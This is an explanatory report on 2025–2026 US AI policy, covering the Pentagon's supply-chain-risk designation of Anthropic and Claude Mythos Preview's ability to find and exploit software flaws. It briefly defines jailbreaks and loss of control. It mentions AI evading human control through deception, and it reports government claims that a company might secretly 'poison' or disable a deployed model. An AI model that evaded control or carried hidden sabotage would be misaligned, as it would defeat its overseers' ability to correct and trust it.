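# US government support for AI companies and its security concerns about their most powerful models

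## How US policy came to favour AI companies

President Donald Trump's second administration, in office since January 2025, has promoted American artificial intelligence (AI) companies and opposed binding rules on them. On 3 July 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan promised that an agency that approves AI models is "never, never going to happen under President Trump", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. Three weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two of its Claude models off the market on security grounds.

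### Models and their risks

An AI model is the trained software behind a product such as a chatbot. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that help determine the model's output for a given input. This definition is close to the one used by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can cut off a customer or withdraw a model. By contrast, anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

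Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Companies build in safeguards that make a model refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is a way of getting the model to comply anyway. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop them. It does not require a malicious user. A government that fears misuse can try to restrict who gets access to a model, but this does little about a system that misbehaves inside its own developer's data centre.

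### What Biden's order required

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered both the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. As examples, the definition listed making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

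Section 4.2 required the Commerce Secretary to make the developers of such models report to the government. They had to disclose the training they were doing or planning, who held the weights, and how they protected both against theft. They also had to share results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

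Section 4.2 required companies to report information, but it did not make them wait for permission before releasing a model. Accounts of the order often make it sound stricter. PPC Land (2026), for instance, says it required developers to run safety tests and share the results before deployment. Until official testing guidance existed, however, companies only had to report the results of any relevant tests they had already run.

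Trump's officials had a better argument when they later complained that the Federal Register text of Biden's order "foreshadowed" an onerous regulatory regime. The word was fair, because section 4.4 commissioned a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models concerned.

### The measures of 2025

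Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group. He did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as part of a batch of rescissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the batch as Executive Order 14148.

The replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed on 23 January and made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It placed no duty on any company. Senior advisers had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

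Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's position on AI to foreign leaders at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, that the administration would resist excessive regulation, that American systems would be free of ideological bias, and that policy would favour workers. He also warned foreign governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. The speech changed no law, but its arguments recur in almost everything the administration has since published on AI.

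The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it together with David Sacks, then special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio in his role as national security adviser. The plan gives agencies instructions and recommendations, many of them about removing rules. Agencies were to ask businesses which federal regulations hindered AI, and then revise or repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was to review investigations it had begun under Biden to check whether they rested on legal theories that burdened AI. Other items promoted the industry more directly, such as a programme to bundle American chips, models and applications for export to allies. The plan also called for government support for open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become global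 standards and so had strategic value, but it left developers to choose between open and closed release.

Help with land and electricity may have benefited the companies as much as lighter regulation. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day and set up a National Energy Dominance Council in February 2025. The White House plan added proposals to exempt ordinary data-centre work from full environmental review, fast-track permits for data centres and their power supplies, and open federal land to both. It also recommended keeping existing power plants from closing early and quickly connecting new sources to the grid, including nuclear and geothermal. Data centres later became a political liability. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that officials had planned to avoid the subject at a September 2026 summit, partly because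 it had become contentious in the midterm elections. Kratsios raised it anyway and ended up telling reporters that data centres were a "community decision".

The last big measure of the year was an executive order against state AI laws, which Trump signed on 11 December. In July the Action Plan had taken a more moderate line, recommending that federal AI money not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but also that Washington not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Trump signed the order after attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed against opposition from both parties (Roll Call, 2026). It told Kratsios and Sacks to draft a national standard, for Congress to pass, that would replace the state rules. Sacks defended the order in an interview, complaining that "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" would be hardest on small companies and startups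 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### The case for promotion

The administration's economic argument starts with the size of the expected gains. America's AI Action Plan predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once, with new medicines and materials among the results. If this is even partly right, delay harms people who would have benefited but never learn what they missed, so no risk assessment of a single model will show the harm. The administration also argues that the main obstacle to these gains is now the slow adoption of existing technology by large organisations, especially hospitals, partly because the rules they work under are complex.

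Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and co-chairs a White House task force on advanced AI, made a related argument about timing. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. Rules written for one year's models may well not cover the dangers of the next year's. That is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, but a weaker reason to have none, since the companies' voluntary practices can go out of date just as fast.

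The administration considers this agenda urgent because of competition with China. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain the economic and military benefits that come with them, and that countries that cannot buy American systems will buy from a rival. Trump said during a visit to Ireland in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). On this view, a rule that binds only American companies looks like a self-imposed handicap.

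Sacks made the strongest version of the argument in May 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed Washington with its ability to find flaws in software. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports him saying that the real issue was that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so", rather than what American labs did, and that the country had to harden its systems before then. On this version of the argument, the capability is dangerous, but restraining American companies would not remove the danger.

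The race argument depends heavily on the six-month gap, however. If rivals are that close behind, a long pause would give away the lead, but a review lasting a few weeks would lose little of it and give defenders some time to repair their software before everyone has the same tools. The argument also applies to the government's own rules. When the administration began to limit model releases in June 2026, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory, the same objection the administration had made to other people's rules.

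Another fear is that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Vance said in Paris that the most aggressive demands for strict rules very often came from firms already ahead in the market. As in other industries, much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, so a large firm can absorb it easily while a small one may give up. Vance's example was the European Union's data protection law, which led some small firms to block European users. Sacks raised a similar suspicion in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. According to Basu, he replied that if they believed in slowing down, they could do so on their own without using Washington to hold back their competitors.

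This argument is strong against fifty separate sets of state rules, but much weaker against Biden's reporting duty. That duty had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which only very large and expensive training runs came near, so it spared the startups and graduate students Vance was speaking for. A company's interest in a rule also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Sacks's reply is incomplete too, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not, which is the usual reason for wanting a common rule.

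### Security in the agenda from the start

The administration's tone changed with the restrictions of 2026, but it had raised safety and security concerns before then. Many observers treated the restrictions as a reversal. Fortune (2026) wrote of a "head-spinning policy pirouette" by an administration that had defined itself against Biden's safety efforts and against licensing. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Yet even Vance had said in Paris that not all safety concerns would be dropped, and had promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. The Action Plan went much further than Vance's remarks.

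Near its end, the White House plan has a section on testing frontier models. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", naming cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan treats the American lead in AI as a reason for testing, because the risks in US companies' models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the models in partnership with their developers. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI on the day the plan appeared, Bullock (2025) put this section first among the parts he welcomed.

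America's AI Action Plan also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", and it proposed a research programme on interpreting and controlling them, led by the Pentagon's research agency. It called for strong export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". So the administration was willing to write a binding rule in 2025 where it saw a weapons risk, though this rule applied to laboratories and not to AI developers.

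Two things changed from Biden's order. Testing became a partnership in which companies had no legal duty to report anything, and the list of dangers to test for got shorter. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed on the list, but the White House section on what to test for does not mention evasion of human control, which the 2023 order had listed alongside them. Research on controlling AI systems remained, but mainly as a way to make them predictable enough for military use. This agenda gave the administration a much stronger reason to act against a model that helps people break into computers than to act on a warning that AI might escape its makers' control.

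### The camps inside the government

Officials have disagreed from early on about how much oversight the security risks justify. Sacks has been the leading advocate of rapid development. He left his White House post in the spring of 2026 but still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Curi places Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in the same camp. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, Curi reports. Their natural allies are the security officials, who gained influence during 2026. The June order gave the director of the National Security Agency the power to decide which models are dangerous enough for early review, and by October Trump had made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar". Populist Republicans distrust the industry itself. *The AI Factions*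 (Gage, 2026) lists "MAGA Populists" separately from a "Tech Right" of investors and technology executives. The populists are more common in Congress than in the departments. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, is investigating what he calls AI's "existential risk".

The camps do not match the departments exactly, as Michael's place among the sceptics of regulation shows, but officials who had little part in writing the promotion agenda held the means to restrict a model. Kratsios's science office in the White House helped write the agenda but has no regulatory authority of its own. One person familiar with the administration's thinking described the office to Curi as a shop of "thinkers". The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, has both the export-control bureau and CAISI. A White House spokesperson called the story of a rift "fake news".

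The disagreement became public in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a process for future AI models "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve medicines before anyone may sell them. Wiles and Sacks, who otherwise wanted different things, both played down the remark, according to Axios. Officials were also arguing over whether the civilian Commerce Department or the security agencies should test the models. Hassett soon retreated, telling CNBC that nobody was thinking of "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

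## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's first serious dispute with a leading AI company began months before officials publicly argued about testing models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and in March 2026 the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the department acted lawfully.

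### The contracts and the two refused uses

The two sides agree on most of the history, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements with the same ceiling around the same time.

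Anthropic's terms for military customers were already looser than its commercial ones, permitting uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit on the department's systems and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

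In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a long exchange of emails with Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei objected to the weapons use mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. He also worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protected Americans less than it seemed to.

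Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile issued a memorandum on 9 January 2026 requiring "any lawful use" language in all of the department's contracts for AI services. Yet the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic was refusing to allow: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the dispute was over who would decide whether to allow these uses if the department later wanted them.

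### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is indispensable.

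Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the department, not to private companies, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. Trump replied on Truth Social at 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred every company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Civilian agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, began ending their use of Claude.

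The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk assessment by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination the next day, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding by the Defense Department that restricts the use of a company's products in military contracts. Hegseth made the finding under two laws, so there have been two lawsuits.

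Congress passed the first law, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it worried that the globalisation of the technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and control, or weapons. To do so, the secretary must find a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The department's 2012 instructions listed foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the adversaries it had in mind. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the move against Anthropic as unprecedented.

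The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power over purchases but defines the risk more broadly. Its definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and does not mention an adversary. An excluded company has 60 days to file a challenge, which goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

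The designation bars contractors from supplying Anthropic's products for the systems it covers and from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on them. In early March the department's chief information officer also ordered Claude removed from all the department's systems within 180 days and extended the prohibition to contracts throughout the defence industry. A contractor could in principle still use Claude for its other customers. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic would have ended that too, but his lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it. In early March, before that concession, several law firms warned clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

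Anthropic therefore stood to lose far more than a $200 million agreement. It estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

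### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. The Center for American Progress dates the signing to the day after the government's action and argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but such contracts usually take more than a few hours to negotiate, so the talks had probably begun before Anthropic's deadline.

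The terms looked similar to what Anthropic had asked for. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal, he said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. But OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and said that the department already reflected the two principles in law and policy. It would also build technical safeguards. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even where the law allowed the use. This was the main point in dispute on surveillance, because Amodei complained that the law had fallen behind the technology.

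In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei described OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. OpenAI had just won the business that Anthropic had lost, so his claims about its motives are weak evidence. He had a better objection to the substance, which was that a limit that depends on current law weakens whenever the law changes or the government reads it differently. But OpenAI's approach had one advantage, because a technical safeguard, if it works, can stop a forbidden use while it is happening, and Anthropic had no way of even detecting one.

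### The case in California

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. In the San Francisco case, before Lin, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. It claimed that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what the statute allows. It also claimed that the president had no power to order the government-wide ban.

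On 26 March, Lin blocked all three measures for the duration of the case. Her injunction still allowed the department to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The government argued that turning down a contract term is not speech, and that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It also asked Lin to defer to the department's predictions about national security. But its account of the risk changed. On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests every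 new version before approving it. A week later Michael filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version.

Parloff's live account of the 30 July hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), describes the question before Lin as whether the department made the designation to punish protected speech. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

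On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She based her finding of retaliation largely on what officials had said. Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because it was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the company's speech, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department granted Anthropic clearances and praised its work.

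This was the most contestable part of Lin's reasoning. Hegseth's ultimatum had tied the designation to the contract terms, not to Amodei's public statements, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal alone might have been enough to prompt it. Lin answered that the government had undercut this explanation itself. Its lawyers told her that the department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If so, Anthropic's accepting the terms on 27 February would not have removed the danger that supposedly justified the designation.

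Lin's other findings depended less on motive. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, not an open refusal to sign a contract. She also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires. It never explained which milder measures it had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin rejected the claim about presidential power, and repeated that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

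### The case in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges gave less weight to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the danger of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a military conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness". According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the decision and Lin's injunction together excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but left it free to work with other agencies, and contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

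The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. It lists one brief supporting the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

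At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed to think that the nature of the technology was almost enough to decide the case. Judge Gregory Katsas said the government still had to worry that the model was "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. These concerns can't fully justify the label, because they apply equally to the models the department was buying from Anthropic's competitors. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model. That left the department's lack of trust in Anthropic, which Katsas and Rao also mentioned. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Hegseth's decision was a spectacular overreach.

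The panel split the same way when it ruled on 25 September. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. He held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Henderson dissented because she thought the law's definition of a supply chain risk did not cover Anthropic.

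Katsas seems to worry less that a company will deliberately disable its model than that the model's built-in limits will make it stop at the wrong moment. A mild precedent occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some prompts until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The military used a different version, which the department tested on its intended tasks before deploying it. Testing reduces the risk but cannot remove it, and judges have good reason to hesitate before telling a defence secretary how much of it to accept. But Anthropic had refused to change its contract terms, which are separate from the model's built-in limits and which the company cannot enforce.

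On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Going into December, the designation under the 2018 law stood, but Lin had struck down the one under section 3252 and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

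### Who decides how the military uses what it buys

The government starts from the principle that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide, within the law, how the country fights, which many critics of its methods would accept. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Blanche said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

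The best evidence that Anthropic asked for more than ordinary contract terms is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander might then have needed a company's permission during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

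Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and she treated the telephone call as an offer to relax that policy. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to how it used Claude in the operation. He had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The principle about command is a good reason not to buy Claude, and nobody in either court denied the department that right. It is a much weaker reason for a designation that also affects other companies' contracts. The government's best answer was that other firms sell the military products with Claude built in, so cancelling the department's own agreement would not remove Claude. Lin pointed out that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with unwanted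 subcontractors. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, likewise contrasted the designation with simply winding down the relationship.

Anthropic's argument that the label was a punishment is supported largely by what officials did around the same time, since people who feared sabotage would hardly have acted as they did. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to keep supplying the military. Michael was still trying to close a deal after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

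They might have done these things if they had held Katsas's narrower worry. An agency can reasonably want Mythos to find flaws in software and still not want Claude's limits to affect weapons. But that worry does not explain why housing regulators had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should have had to give it up for civilian work. The breadth of the February orders is the strongest evidence that they were punishment, and the government's lawyers defended that breadth less than any other part of its action.

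The effect on other companies may outlast the case. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. A supplier will hesitate to request a contract clause if it knows that a dispute over the clause could cost it billions of dollars.

### The June memorandum

The dispute did not slow the government's adoption of AI. In early June, while the D.C. Circuit was still considering the case, Trump issued a memorandum pressing national-security agencies to move faster. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. The administration could want closer partnerships and still exclude Anthropic because Hegseth's January policy already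 required every company selling AI services to the department to accept any lawful use.

In this dispute, the government treated Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude as the security problem, and its remedy was a contract with fewer limits. It did not argue that Claude was too capable or that the public should lose access to it. The Commerce Department did restrict two newer Anthropic models days after the memorandum, citing concerns about what people might do with them.

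## Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 executive order

On 7 April 2026, a month after suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the heads of several of the largest American banks about the model. Eight weeks later, Trump signed an executive order on the security of frontier models. He had refused to sign a nearly identical order in May.

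### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, ranked the model above "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance, and it also developed many exploits, which are ways of using a flaw to attack a system.

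Anthropic gave details only of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. For many flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that would let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime.

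Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, scored 66.6 per cent, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*.

Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write code and reason. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough coding model will also have built one that is good at hacking, even if it didn't intend to. Anthropic expected this to happen soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new ones on a less risky Claude Opus model, and hoped eventually to release models as capable as Mythos Preview widely.

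Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. A hospital or small bank outside the programme benefited only when its suppliers repaired their products. In October Anthropic opened a broader programme with three levels of access for qualified security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into it.

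### How officials reacted

Anthropic briefed senior officials before the announcement, according to a source in Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). About a week before the release, Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms about AI security and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report cited in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Elon Musk was also on the call and traces Vance's concern to a White House briefing on Mythos. Vance, whose tone had changed since his speech in Paris, reportedly told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

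The meeting with the banks is better documented, because Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed it on Fox News. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, brought the executives to the Treasury to discuss the cyber risks. Most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites unnamed people who said the meeting was meant to make sure that banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. A spokesperson for Canada's finance ministry confirmed to Reuters that the ministry and the central bank also met bank executives that Friday and discussed the model.

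Ten days after the announcement, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei. Both sides confirmed the meeting and called it productive. The White House said they had discussed collaboration and "shared approaches and protocols" for dealing with the technology as it grows, while Anthropic listed cybersecurity, the American lead in AI, and AI safety. Unnamed sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that Bessent joined the meeting, and that both sides had tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. In the same article, one unnamed official claimed that "every agency except [the Department of] War" wanted to use Anthropic's technology. Another complained that the company was using its "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and was succeeding.

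Officials feared the model but also wanted to use it for defence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access for itself. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies that it was preparing protections so that they could begin using Mythos, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CEO met with Trump's White House chief of staff* (2026), a secondary account. A White House official told the Associated Press that any new technology for federal use would first need a period of technical evaluation (*White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

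Departments soon disagreed over who should lead. Bessent took charge of much of the response and grew alarmed in private at how slowly AI policy was moving. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, describe a turf fight between Bessent and the White House cyber office led by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep leading the evaluation of models, but the intelligence agencies wanted that role themselves. The agencies had a practical case. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, pointed out that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' knowledge of advanced hacking.

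By late May the White House was already controlling who could use Mythos, without any published rule. It had blocked Anthropic from admitting more companies to Glasswing, according to press reports that Kahn cites. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, yet officials examined the expansion of OpenAI's access programme less closely. Kahn described the result as a kind of ad hoc licensing for one model.

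### The May draft and the cancelled ceremony

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would create a regular procedure for giving the government early access to models. Under a leaked draft, developers could volunteer their most capable models for government review up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects classified networks, would lead the secret tests to decide which models qualified.

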